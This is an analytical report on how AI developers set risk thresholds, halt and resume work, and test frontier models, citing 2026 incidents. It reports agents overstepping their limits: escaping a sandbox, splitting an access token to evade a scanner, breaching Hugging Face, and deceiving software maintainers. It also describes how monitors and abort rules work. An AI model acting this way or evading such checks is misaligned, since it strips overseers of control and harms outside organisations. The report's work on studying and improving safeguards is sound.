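The range for vetted customers is wide because low-skill criminals would rarely pass an identity check, but government hackers could pose as an ordinary company.

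Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year as a reference for unacceptable harm, a figure adapted from state laws that apply it to a single incident. The estimate for a public API is $67.9 billion a year, so a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level (1 / 67.9) to get below the reference. Even the lowest baseline gives $13.6 billion. But the conclusion depends heavily on the reference. OpenAI defines severe economic harm as hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and $67.9 billion a year would fall below that.

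### Which numbers are guesses

Only the $500 billion total has an outside source. Anterola and colleagues describe the rest as their own illustrative estimates: the division into ten kinds of attack, the numbers of attempts, the success rates and the exposure percentages. They chose the ten rows so that the baseline would add up to $500 billion. They acknowledge that the 73% share of extra harm from low-skill and mid-level attacks results from how they divided the total.

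Counting only extra attempts lowers the result, because it assumes that existing attackers gain nothing from the model. If existing phishing attempts also succeeded 12% of the time, the extra harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. The main estimate also leaves out the ways AI helps defenders, which raises the result. If better defences cancelled half of the extra harm from low-skill and mid-level attacks, the total would fall to about $43 billion.

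The ransomware figure shows how uncertain the inputs are. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the chance of completing this kind of attack by multiplying the success rates of its stages, such as breaking in and moving through the network. The result was 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% they used. They do not resolve the discrepancy. If 8.4% replaced 60% for both kinds of attack that use it, the total would be about $52 billion, so the conclusion about public access would still hold.

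By the same method, a model that never completes The Last Ones still adds $49.9 billion a year, about 50 times the reference. The dollar figure therefore can't be used to distinguish the models that need extra safeguards from earlier ones that don't. Anterola and colleagues instead propose that a developer must strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete The Last Ones at all, with 100 million tokens and a fixed set of tools. They also propose higher thresholds for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into hardened targets without help. They argue that going from no completions to some is a real change in ability, and would justify the trigger even if the dollar figures were wrong.

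Anterola and colleagues set the rule as a lower confidence limit above zero so that one noisy run can't decide the outcome, but with the method they chose, a single successful run is enough to raise the limit above zero. The chance of triggering the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that completes the attack 2% of the time would trigger it in 18% of tests with 10 runs and in 87% of tests with 100. They want the number of runs fixed in advance but don't say what it should be.

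### Why biology yields no number

The same formula applies to biological weapons, with deaths and injuries in place of dollars, but none of its three factors can be observed. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that their yearly number is effectively zero, nobody has seen a modern attacker complete every stage, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can refine their guesses and attach ranges to them, but they have no record of attacks to test them against, whereas cybersecurity researchers can correct a bad estimate when breach reports come in.

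Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. The chance of completing all six is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Current tests mostly measure the stages that depend on information. If a novice has an 80% chance of planning correctly, perfect advice would raise it to 100%, but this would increase the overall chance by only a quarter. Raising the chance of success at a later stage that needs laboratory skill from 2% to 20% would increase the overall chance tenfold. One widely used test of planning knowledge no longer distinguishes between the best models, and these models score about 52% on a test of practical virology, compared with about 22% for experts. But in trials that cover most of the process, the measured help from models is small and uneven.

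The laboratory stages are a weaker barrier than simply multiplying their success probabilities suggests. An attacker may have several routes through a stage, and two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance that at least one succeeds. Anterola and colleagues also cite work on laboratory robots and AI design tools that could reduce the need for laboratory skill.

They can therefore describe a threshold but not apply it. It would trigger action when simulations based on expert estimates show that a model multiplies the chance of a complete attack by more than a set factor, such as two, in the 90th-percentile case. Most of that increase would have to come from the stages that now hold attackers back. No panel has produced those estimates in a form that several companies accept. Until one does, the lower biology thresholds rest on similar wording, and each company decides whether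 a model fits it.

### A speed limit for AI research

Automated AI research could make every other risk arrive sooner, but it has no particular victim or method of attack, so there is nothing to put into the formula. Anterola and colleagues propose to measure the pace of progress instead:

> pace = (new model's score − earlier model's score) / years between them

A company crosses the threshold if its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, rises at least five times as fast as its baseline pace over three months or more. The baseline must come from a fixed period. If it moved with the trend, a company that accelerated steadily might never appear to cross the threshold.

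OpenAI's threshold, five times the normal pace for three months, gives 15 months of progress, or 12 more than usual. Anthropic's, twice the normal pace for a year, also gives 12 extra months. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the two thresholds as equivalent on this measure, and choose OpenAI's as the minimum that all three companies have implicitly accepted.

Mythos Preview scored 161 points on Anthropic's own version of the index, compared with 145 for Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is a gain of about 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, from two older Claude models, was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast, well short of the fivefold threshold.

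However, the proposed rule could miss a long, steady acceleration. A company that progressed at three times its normal pace for a year would make 24 extra months of progress, twice what either company's standard requires, without crossing its threshold. A limit on total extra progress over any 12 months would catch both this and a short burst.

The rule also detects acceleration late. A model's score reflects work done before that model could help with research, so the acceleration it causes appears only in its successors' scores. Anthropic's threshold allows for expected as well as observed progress, which mattered in November 2026. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. One day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos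 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the first is about the company's research and the second is about one model.

A score would be easier for outsiders to check than a forecast, but a company could delay a release to lower its apparent pace, and a sudden jump might come from more computing power instead of automation. Anterola and colleagues respond to the second problem by arguing that much faster progress calls for more safety measures whatever its cause.

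### False alarms and misses

Wherever a company puts the line, some safe models will score above it and some dangerous ones below. A false alarm costs money and delays useful products. A miss can cost lives. If acting in time prevents the harm, a company should act whenever

> chance that the model is dangerous > F / (F + M)

where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. If a miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, the company should act on a chance of about 5%. If it is 100 times as costly, a chance of 1% is enough. This is the best argument for the "cannot rule out" rule, since nobody could say that a model with a 1% chance of being dangerous had been shown to exceed anything.

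The same reasoning helps set the threshold on a test. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and each false alarm counts as one unit of loss.

| Act at a score of | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 618 | 3,018 |
| 50% | 10 | 90 | 290 | 1,090 |
| 40% | 2 | 270 | 310 | 470 |
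| 30% | 1 | 540 | 560 | 640 |

The best threshold is 50% if missing a dangerous model counts as a loss of 20 units, and 40% if it counts as a loss of 100. Lowering it further isn't worthwhile in either case. At 20 units per miss, moving the threshold from 50% to 40% catches 8 more dangerous models, which avoids a loss of 160 units, but flags 180 more safe ones. At 100 units per miss, moving it from 40% to 30% catches one more dangerous model, which avoids a loss of 100 units, but flags 270 more safe ones.

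The threshold can also be lower when the response to an alarm is less disruptive. If crossing it leads only to fuller testing, with a tenth of the loss from a halt, the best threshold is 40% even when a miss causes a loss of 20 units. It therefore makes sense to set a low alert threshold that triggers more tests and a higher capability threshold that delays a release. Open weights need a lower threshold than an API because nobody can recall them, which makes a miss permanent.

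The developer bears most of the cost of a delay, while the public bears most of the cost of an attack. A developer that counted a miss as only twice as bad as a false alarm would choose the 60% line, which it would calculate to have a total cost of 78 units. If a miss actually costs 100 units, the total is 3,018 units, more than six times the total for the best line. If a company publishes its threshold without the costs behind it, outsiders can't tell whether it has made this mistake.

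### Judgement or fixed numbers

Anthropic argues that AI changes too fast for it to say in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In its policy, Anthropic therefore asks for a strong argument that the risk is low instead of a particular score. Experience supports this approach, since several tests have become too easy for models within a year or two, and a score chosen in 2024 might now be far too easy to reach. Google also acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis.

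A company can then decide what counts as a strong argument after it has seen the results, when a finished product is ready for release. Anthropic points out that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Outside reviewers could check the company's judgment, but Anthropic's policy requires their review only when a report on a model that has crossed the AI research threshold leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps govern the company asks for a review.

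A fixed number lets outsiders see whether a company kept its word. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the policy as one that "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. A number also helps staff who have to recommend a delay, because they can point to a rule their managers approved before anyone knew the result.

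But a threshold is useful only if the test measures the model's abilities well. A company could stay below the threshold by giving the model fewer tokens or worse tools, or it could train its models on similar tasks until the score means little. Specifying the test procedure along with the threshold addresses the first problem, and Anterola and colleagues do this by setting the token budget. Using new, secret tasks helps with the second problem. Neither helps with a danger that nobody has thought to measure.

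A numerical threshold and expert judgment can work together if a score above the threshold always triggers the response, whatever the company's experts think of the test, but a score below it is never enough to clear a model. The experts could then still call for safeguards based on other evidence. If they later concluded that the threshold was in the wrong place, they could move it for future models and report the next few results against both the old and new thresholds.

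## Halting work and deciding when it may resume

A threshold has little effect unless the company has decided in advance what happens when a model crosses it. Evaluators need to know whom to tell, someone must have the authority to halt work, and staff must know which work the halt covers and what conditions must be met before it resumes. Companies have published far less about these conditions than about thresholds.

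### Whom to tell, what to halt and how fast

The people running a test should be able to stop it immediately without asking anyone. Halting training or a release is far more disruptive, so a named person or committee should decide, within a stated time. The plan should make stopping the default if they don't decide in time. If the committee can't meet until Thursday, for example, the work should stop until then, because otherwise a slow decision has the same effect as a decision to continue.

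Outsiders whose systems may be affected should hear early too, since they can't protect themselves from something they don't know about.

The scope of the halt should depend on the suspected cause. If a flaw in a shared sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) let one agent escape, every run in that sandbox is at risk, including runs of older models. If the cause is the model's own behaviour, the halt should cover that model wherever it runs. The cause may be unknown in the first hours, so it is safer to halt work widely and then resume it in stages. Some safety research has to continue or restart early, because it includes the tests a company needs to justify resuming the rest of its work.

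### OpenAI's halts before the release of Astra

OpenAI had to make several of these decisions in the summer of 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which the company published on July 20, describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model behaved in ways that the company's tests had not revealed. Staff had told it to post the results of one experiment only on Slack, a workplace chat service. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then posted the results on the public site GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions specified. In another task, a security scanner blocked the model for using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later, so that the scanner never detected the whole token.

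OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. On that basis it restored limited access, and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

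A small replay is weak evidence. If OpenAI had replayed 20 serious violations and the monitor had caught them all, it could still have been missing up to 14% of such violations, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always repeat its bad behaviour in a replay. The severity ratings are also debatable. One missed command would have killed every process the model had permission to kill, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

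On July 21, OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident. During a test of hacking ability, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had authorised, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had switched off its deployment safeguards for the test to measure the agents' full ability. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as a research prototype that the company never meant to release.

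OpenAI could have stopped the test earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation.

After the breach, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the other workloads one at a time. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards, on the latest models intended for release.

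Astra had no part in the breach, but its test results led to the next halt. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber, the higher of the company's two thresholds. It announced this the next day. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls and let the others continue.

On August 18, OpenAI described how it would handle future alerts. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging the activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls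 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as an immediate halt, which is stronger than OpenAI's wording. The two periods total an hour, as long as the earlier model took to find the hole in its sandbox.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of Astra with tools.

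OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, while the company used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. It restarted the large run ten days later. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser.

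In the same announcement, OpenAI explained why it was releasing the model anyway. Without the production filters, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. In honeypots based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The company released Astra on September 3 but at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

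OpenAI promised on August 18 to revise its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It judged Astra on September 1 without waiting for a new definition of Critical, using the wording of the framework's second version, from April 2025. According to Astra's system card, the framework requires safeguards even for internal use of a model at this level. New Astra models now have to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, and access to them as coding agents is restricted at first.

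### A standard written after the halt

For a model at the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". One criticism is that this condition is circular, because OpenAI writes the standard it has to meet, and can write it after the halt, when it already knows which safeguards it has. An internal safety committee reviews the decision, but even if it followed the procedure perfectly, outsiders would still not know whether the standard was high or low.

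OpenAI's restarts have the same weakness. "Considerably more" is too vague to serve as a threshold, and the large training run resumed once new requirements "were put in place", without a published figure for how well they had to work.

OpenAI defends its flexibility by arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do, and that test conditions never perfectly match real use. Its vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, said the requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", eWeek reports. The argument has some merit, since a criterion written in 2025 would probably not have covered a model that splits an access token in two.

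A company can publish general conditions for resuming work in advance, without fixing every detail, and add specific ones within days of a halt, when it knows what went wrong but not yet how well the repair works. This lets it respond to the actual failure without leaving it free to fit the standard to the result.

Companies already accept outside standards for the security of model weights. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels, according to how strong an attacker the protection should withstand, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to them. Nobody has published comparable levels for monitors or for the containment of agents.

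### Separate bars for halting and resuming

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause some of its work and notify other developers, who would pause similar work. The developers would resume only after reaching a stricter safety threshold than the one that triggered the pause.

Setting a stricter threshold for resuming work than for halting it makes a company less likely to resume by luck. Suppose a company halts when more than 4 of 400 attacks on its agents succeed, and resumes when a new test finds 4 or fewer. If attacks really succeed 1.5% of the time and the company repairs nothing, it still has a 28% chance of passing the second test. If it may resume only when none of the 400 attacks succeeds, the chance falls to about 0.2%. The stricter threshold can also delay work after a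 good repair, since a system with a success rate of only 0.1% would fail the test about a third of the time.

When a dangerous capability caused the halt, the bar for resuming has to measure the safeguards rather than the capability, because the capability doesn't go away. Astra could presumably hack as well on the day its training resumed as on the day it stopped. Alaga and Schuett leave open how strong the safeguards must be for each capability, which is the hardest part of the problem.

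### A criterion an outsider could check

A company whose coding agent has escaped from its sandbox could adopt the conditions in the following table. The numbers are invented. The last column compares the conditions with the evidence in OpenAI's posts of August 18 and September 1.

| Condition for restarting | Evidence required | OpenAI's two posts |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows the cause | An outside team repeats the escape in a sealed copy of the old environment and can't repeat it in the new one | Left to a technical report, which OpenAI published on August 26 |
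| The sandbox holds | Outside testers with a model of equal ability find no way out in 200 hours | New isolation rules and red teaming, but no pass mark |
| The monitor notices violations | It catches all of 408 planted violations, of kinds its engineers have not seen | Coverage and time limits, but no miss rate |
| Staff can stop the work | They stop every run within 10 minutes in three unannounced drills | A time limit for pausing, but no drills |
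| The model respects its limits | It makes no attempt to leave the sandbox in 408 new tasks | No attempts by Astra in the honeypots |

As with the explosives chatbot, 408 trials without a failure are enough to support a 1% limit, even allowing for up to three attempts. The planted violations should come from many tasks, so that the trials are close to independent. The condition on the model's behaviour deserves the least weight, because the model may recognise the test. The sandbox and the stop drills don't depend on the model's good behaviour, so they should have to pass even if the model seems harmless.

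The company should publish its conditions for resuming work within a week of the halt and before it tests any repair. If it changes a condition later, it should publish the old version next to the new one. Before work resumes, an outside reviewer whose fee doesn't depend on the answer should state for each condition whether the company has met it and how many attempts the company needed. Details that would help an attacker can stay confidential as long as the reviewer sees them.

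Even then, the work should return in stages. The company might run the work at a tenth of its normal scale for two weeks, with the original halting rule still in force. OpenAI's restricted period for new Astra models follows the same logic. An early return to small-scale work also produces a record of how the repaired system behaves in ordinary use, which no test can provide.

### When the test itself does harm

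Evaluators can also cause the harm they are trying to prevent. To find out what a model could do for a capable attacker, they may switch off its filters and give it tools and internet access. The Hugging Face breach began with such a test, and Axios reports that Anthropic afterwards found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.

Anthropic disclosed four such cases between July and September 2026. Its evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites. In most of these, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

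The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs.

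The institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. Errors in some task instructions had also led agents to believe they could not succeed without going beyond the task. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed, so this doesn't fully explain what happened.

AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines, and they cut off internal access to the most capable models. But the agents' behaviour had begun on July 25, and the alert came on July 28. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. An evaluator who records only the time from alert to shutdown will miss most of the delay.

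AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and named three changes: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of its test design, which includes checking that each task can be solved in the intended way. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that the institute had made these changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most evaluations.

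AISI announced its conditions for restarting before it met them, which makes its restart easier to check than OpenAI's. However, the conditions had no pass marks, and AISI itself judged whether it had met them.

### Conditions for aborting a run

An abort condition is a stopping rule for safety. It ends a run because of what the agent or the equipment is doing, even if the evaluators still need more data. The cases of 2026 suggest at least three abort conditions.

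| Abort when | What it would have caught | What to stop |
|---|---|---|
| An agent contacts a real system in a way the plan doesn't allow | The false accounts and messages in AISI's test | All runs of the same task or on the same network |
| Monitoring fails or falls behind | Days of activity that nobody was watching | Every run that the monitor covers |
| An agent has access that nobody can explain | The models that reached the internet from OpenAI's sandbox in May | Every run in the same environment |

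The first condition requires a precise list of what the agents may do. If the agents need the internet to download tools, the evaluators can allow downloads from named sites and stop work if an agent tries to create an account, send a message or upload a file. The network controls should also block these actions, since an alert that arrives after a message has gone out is too late to protect the recipient.

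A run should pause automatically if its monitoring fails. The gap in the records may have an innocent cause, such as a full disk, but nobody can know that without checking. The run should also pause automatically if the monitor works but its alerts arrive faster than people can read them.

Unexplained access is the earliest of the three signs. An agent might hold a password that nobody gave it, reach a machine outside its network, or know the answer to a task it hasn't solved. Noting the access and letting the run finish is dangerous, even though no harm may have happened yet, as OpenAI's experience in May and June shows. An alert is of little use unless the plan states in advance that an alert ends the run.

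Stopping a single run may not be enough, because agents can work together. In the Hugging Face incident, they shared a message board. In AISI's test, one agent left public offers of collaboration on GitHub, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Evaluators should therefore stop all related runs, then remove whatever the agents left behind before repeating the task. AISI worked with GitHub to remove this material and notify the users the agents had contacted.

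For most alerts, it makes sense to pause first and investigate afterwards. Suppose half an hour of idle computing costs $25,000 and a real escape would cost $25 million. By the rule for weighing false alarms against misses, pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds about 0.1%. OpenAI's 30-minute rule lets the activity continue while staff investigate, but the monitoring it built for Astra's outside users automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. Automatic stopping would suit internal research at least as well, since the breach happened there.

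The abort procedure itself needs testing. *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), guidance from the Australian government, advises organisations to rehearse emergency shutdowns, make sure operators can isolate systems, and give agents only short-lived credentials that can be revoked quickly. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to contain an agent.

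### Anthropic's pause policy

A company can also decide not to promise to halt. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It now argues in the policy that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

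The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, organised a statement in November 2026 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24.

Anthropic's argument is strongest against long pauses, during which competitors could overtake the company. It is much weaker against a two-week halt to repair a leaking test environment, as OpenAI's experience suggests. OpenAI paused in July and released its most capable model in September. Anthropic's argument also allows it to promise to pause whenever the other leading developers do, which is close to what Alaga and Schuett proposed.

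Anthropic has shown it is still willing to slow down by choice. The training delay Amodei announced on November 30 will last until at least January, while smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is a fair objection to the delay as a way of gaining time. The delay's value for security depends on what Anthropic repairs in those weeks, which outsiders can't tell from a date alone. They could judge whether the delay had achieved its purpose if Anthropic published, before January, the tests its security must pass before pretraining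 begins.

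## Who writes the testing methods

Anthropic would have to choose those tests itself. Many organisations, including government laboratories, standards bodies, industry groups and non-profits, publish advice on testing frontier models, but they have not settled which attacks evaluators must try, when evaluators may stop, or which results oblige a developer to act. None of these organisations can make a developer follow its methods.

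### NIST and CAISSI

The US government's centre for AI testing is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's recent documents therefore use "SI" where earlier ones used "AI". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and helps industry write voluntary standards.

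NIST's main text on method is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. The draft gives advice on choosing a benchmark, running it, and reporting the results. A benchmark gives a model prepared tasks, so it can't replace tests with adaptive attackers. NIST acknowledges that benchmarks can't meet every objective and planned further guidelines for other kinds of tests. On November 24, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) requested comments on a draft about measuring how much a model helps people.

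NIST has also worked on the statistics. In a February 2026 report, it analysed the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, using statistical models that allow for differences between questions. These statistical models often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. All three benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so the report, like the trials of optstop, doesn't show how well the method handles rare dangerous behaviour.

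The misuse-risk guidance, NIST AI 800-1, addresses the decisions in a safeguard evaluation more directly. NIST released a first draft in July 2024, and its web page *Guidelines* (2024), last updated in January 2025, lists a second. The guidance advises developers to decide how much misuse risk they will accept and to have red teams attack their safeguards. It leaves the amount of risk and the length of the attack to the developer.

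NIST's most useful text on attack families is its taxonomy of attacks, which has a new draft dated November 9, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026). According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft concentrates on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. NIST is taking comments until December 18. Evaluators could use the index to check a coverage table for missing rows, but they would still have to decide which rows to test and how much effort to spend on each.

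NIST opened a broader draft, NIST AI 200-2 or "TEVV-Athlon", for comment from August 7 to October 6, 2026 (NIST, 2026). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as adaptable to everything from simple statistical models to agents. A framework that broad can help evaluators organise a test, but it is unlikely to specify how many hours experts should spend attempting a biology jailbreak.

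NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) offers ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents. One is to verify and strengthen containment after an incident before agents resume work.

### The UK institute's tools and priorities

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) may have influenced testing more through software than through written guidance. It released Inspect, its free testing software, in May 2024, and a companion collection now contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. AISI reports that Apollo Research gave up its own testing framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and that METR built its evaluation platform on the software.

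Shared software makes it easier to repeat a test and compare the logs. People still have to choose the attacks and the acceptable failure rate. But a default setting in a popular tool can become a standard without anyone deciding that it should. The 1% cutoff for optstop's guard against missing rare successes is one such setting.

AISI set out its priorities in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on October 12, 2026. It argues that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. It wants to work with developers on the practices and controls it considers most urgent, which could later inform formal standards, but says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". The document describes a programme of work, so evaluators still need separate instructions for running a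 test.

### The international network's guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026, it completed its first best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests.

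The NAAIMES guidance does not cover red teaming, trials with human volunteers, tests of how a model tends to behave, or most of the problems specific to testing agents. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator who follows it carefully will have a well-measured score but no threshold to compare it with.

Its advice on repeated testing is more specific. Evaluators should divide their tasks into three sets that don't overlap:

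- two to five tasks for exploring how the model behaves
- 70% to 80% of the tasks for adjusting prompts and settings
- 20% to 30% for the final result, which evaluators shouldn't look at while making adjustments

This split can leave too few tasks for a precise answer. If a benchmark has 100 tasks and the evaluators keep 25 for the end, a score near 50% on those 25 has a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more.

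The network recommends running several trials per task and using a power analysis to estimate how many tasks are needed to detect a difference of a given size, but it sets no minimum amount of testing. It also suggests worst-case statistics for risk assessment, because an average can hide the most serious failures. The glossary describes preregistration as best practice: evaluators write, review and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start work with the model. If evaluators preregistered safeguard tests, they would have to state in advance what they could claim if the tests found no failures.

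According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute recommends that evaluators be open about their aims and methods but keep sensitive weapons data and jailbreak details secret. The network plans to give particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

### International and European standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, whose members are national standards bodies. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A certified company must assess its risks, assign responsibilities and review its performance. Certification covers this management process and not the safety of a particular model, so a certified company could still test its models with weak attacks.

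The committee also has a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, and in 2025 it was working on a part about red teaming. That part could give the field common terms and steps. A document meant for every kind of AI system would probably leave its users to define the attacker, the effort and the pass mark.

The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in 2023 to write standards to help companies comply with the AI Act. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. The first public enquiry, on a draft standard for quality management, opened that October. These standards are for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not for frontier models as such. The Commission's Code of Practice provides the detail for frontier models. NAAIMES notes that the Code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, meaning that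 the test is sound and its results also hold outside the test.

### Industry groups and independent evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum based its 2025 report on capability assessments mainly on its own members' practices. The report puts tests that need fewer resources first and has the developer simulate a whole attack only if those tests can't establish that the risk is low. This gives developers a reason to move from one test to the next, but the report doesn't set a number of trials for any test.

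The Frontier Model Forum leaves the thresholds to each company's policy, and its report doesn't cover tests of new safeguards or assessments by third parties. The Forum also accepts that any method that rigorously links evidence to conclusions "may be equally valid". This flexibility is useful while the science is changing, but it makes it hard to show that a member departed from the report. The more demanding advice is to separate the people who assess a model from those who develop it, and to make someone accountable for acting on the results.

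MLCommons goes further towards a common pass mark. Its AILuminate benchmark from December 2024 gives chatbots one of five grades for their answers to a fixed set of hazardous prompts. To get the top grade, a chatbot must give harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of the prompts. The other four grades depend on how it compares with reference models. The grades are easy to understand, but developers don't have to halt a release because of a bad one.

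Independent evaluators can publish a method without waiting for dozens of members to agree. METR's draft framework specifies when an imaginary developer should test. NAAIMES recommends METR's separate example protocol for problems specific to agents, such as isolating them safely. FAR.AI set a 75% threshold in its definition of a universal jailbreak, but another evaluator could choose 50% and report more universal jailbreaks on the same model.

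### What all of these texts leave open

| Body | Document | Date | Attack families | Stopping | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | AI 800-2 (draft) | January 2026 | Covers benchmarks only | Advice on running a benchmark | Not its subject |
| NIST | AI 800-1, misuse risk (second draft) | January 2025 | Advises red teaming | Left to the developer | Developer decides how much risk to accept |
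| NIST | Attack taxonomy (draft) | November 2026 | Names and sorts attacks | Not its subject | Not its subject |
| AISI | Inspect and related tools | From May 2024 | User chooses | Optional, with optstop | User chooses |
| NAAIMES | Guidance on automated tests | July 2026 | Excludes red teaming | Power analysis, no minimum | Excludes interpretation |
| ISO/IEC | 42001 | December 2023 | Company chooses | Company chooses | Company sets its own criteria |
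| CEN and CENELEC | AI Act standards (drafts) | From October 2025 | For high-risk systems, not frontier models | Same | Same |
| Frontier Model Forum | *Frontier Capability Assessments* | April 2025 | Excludes tests of new safeguards | Go deeper if a cheaper test can't show low risk | Each company's own |
| MLCommons | AILuminate | December 2024 | Fixed prompts, with a separate jailbreak test | Ends with the set of prompts | Grades, with no required action |
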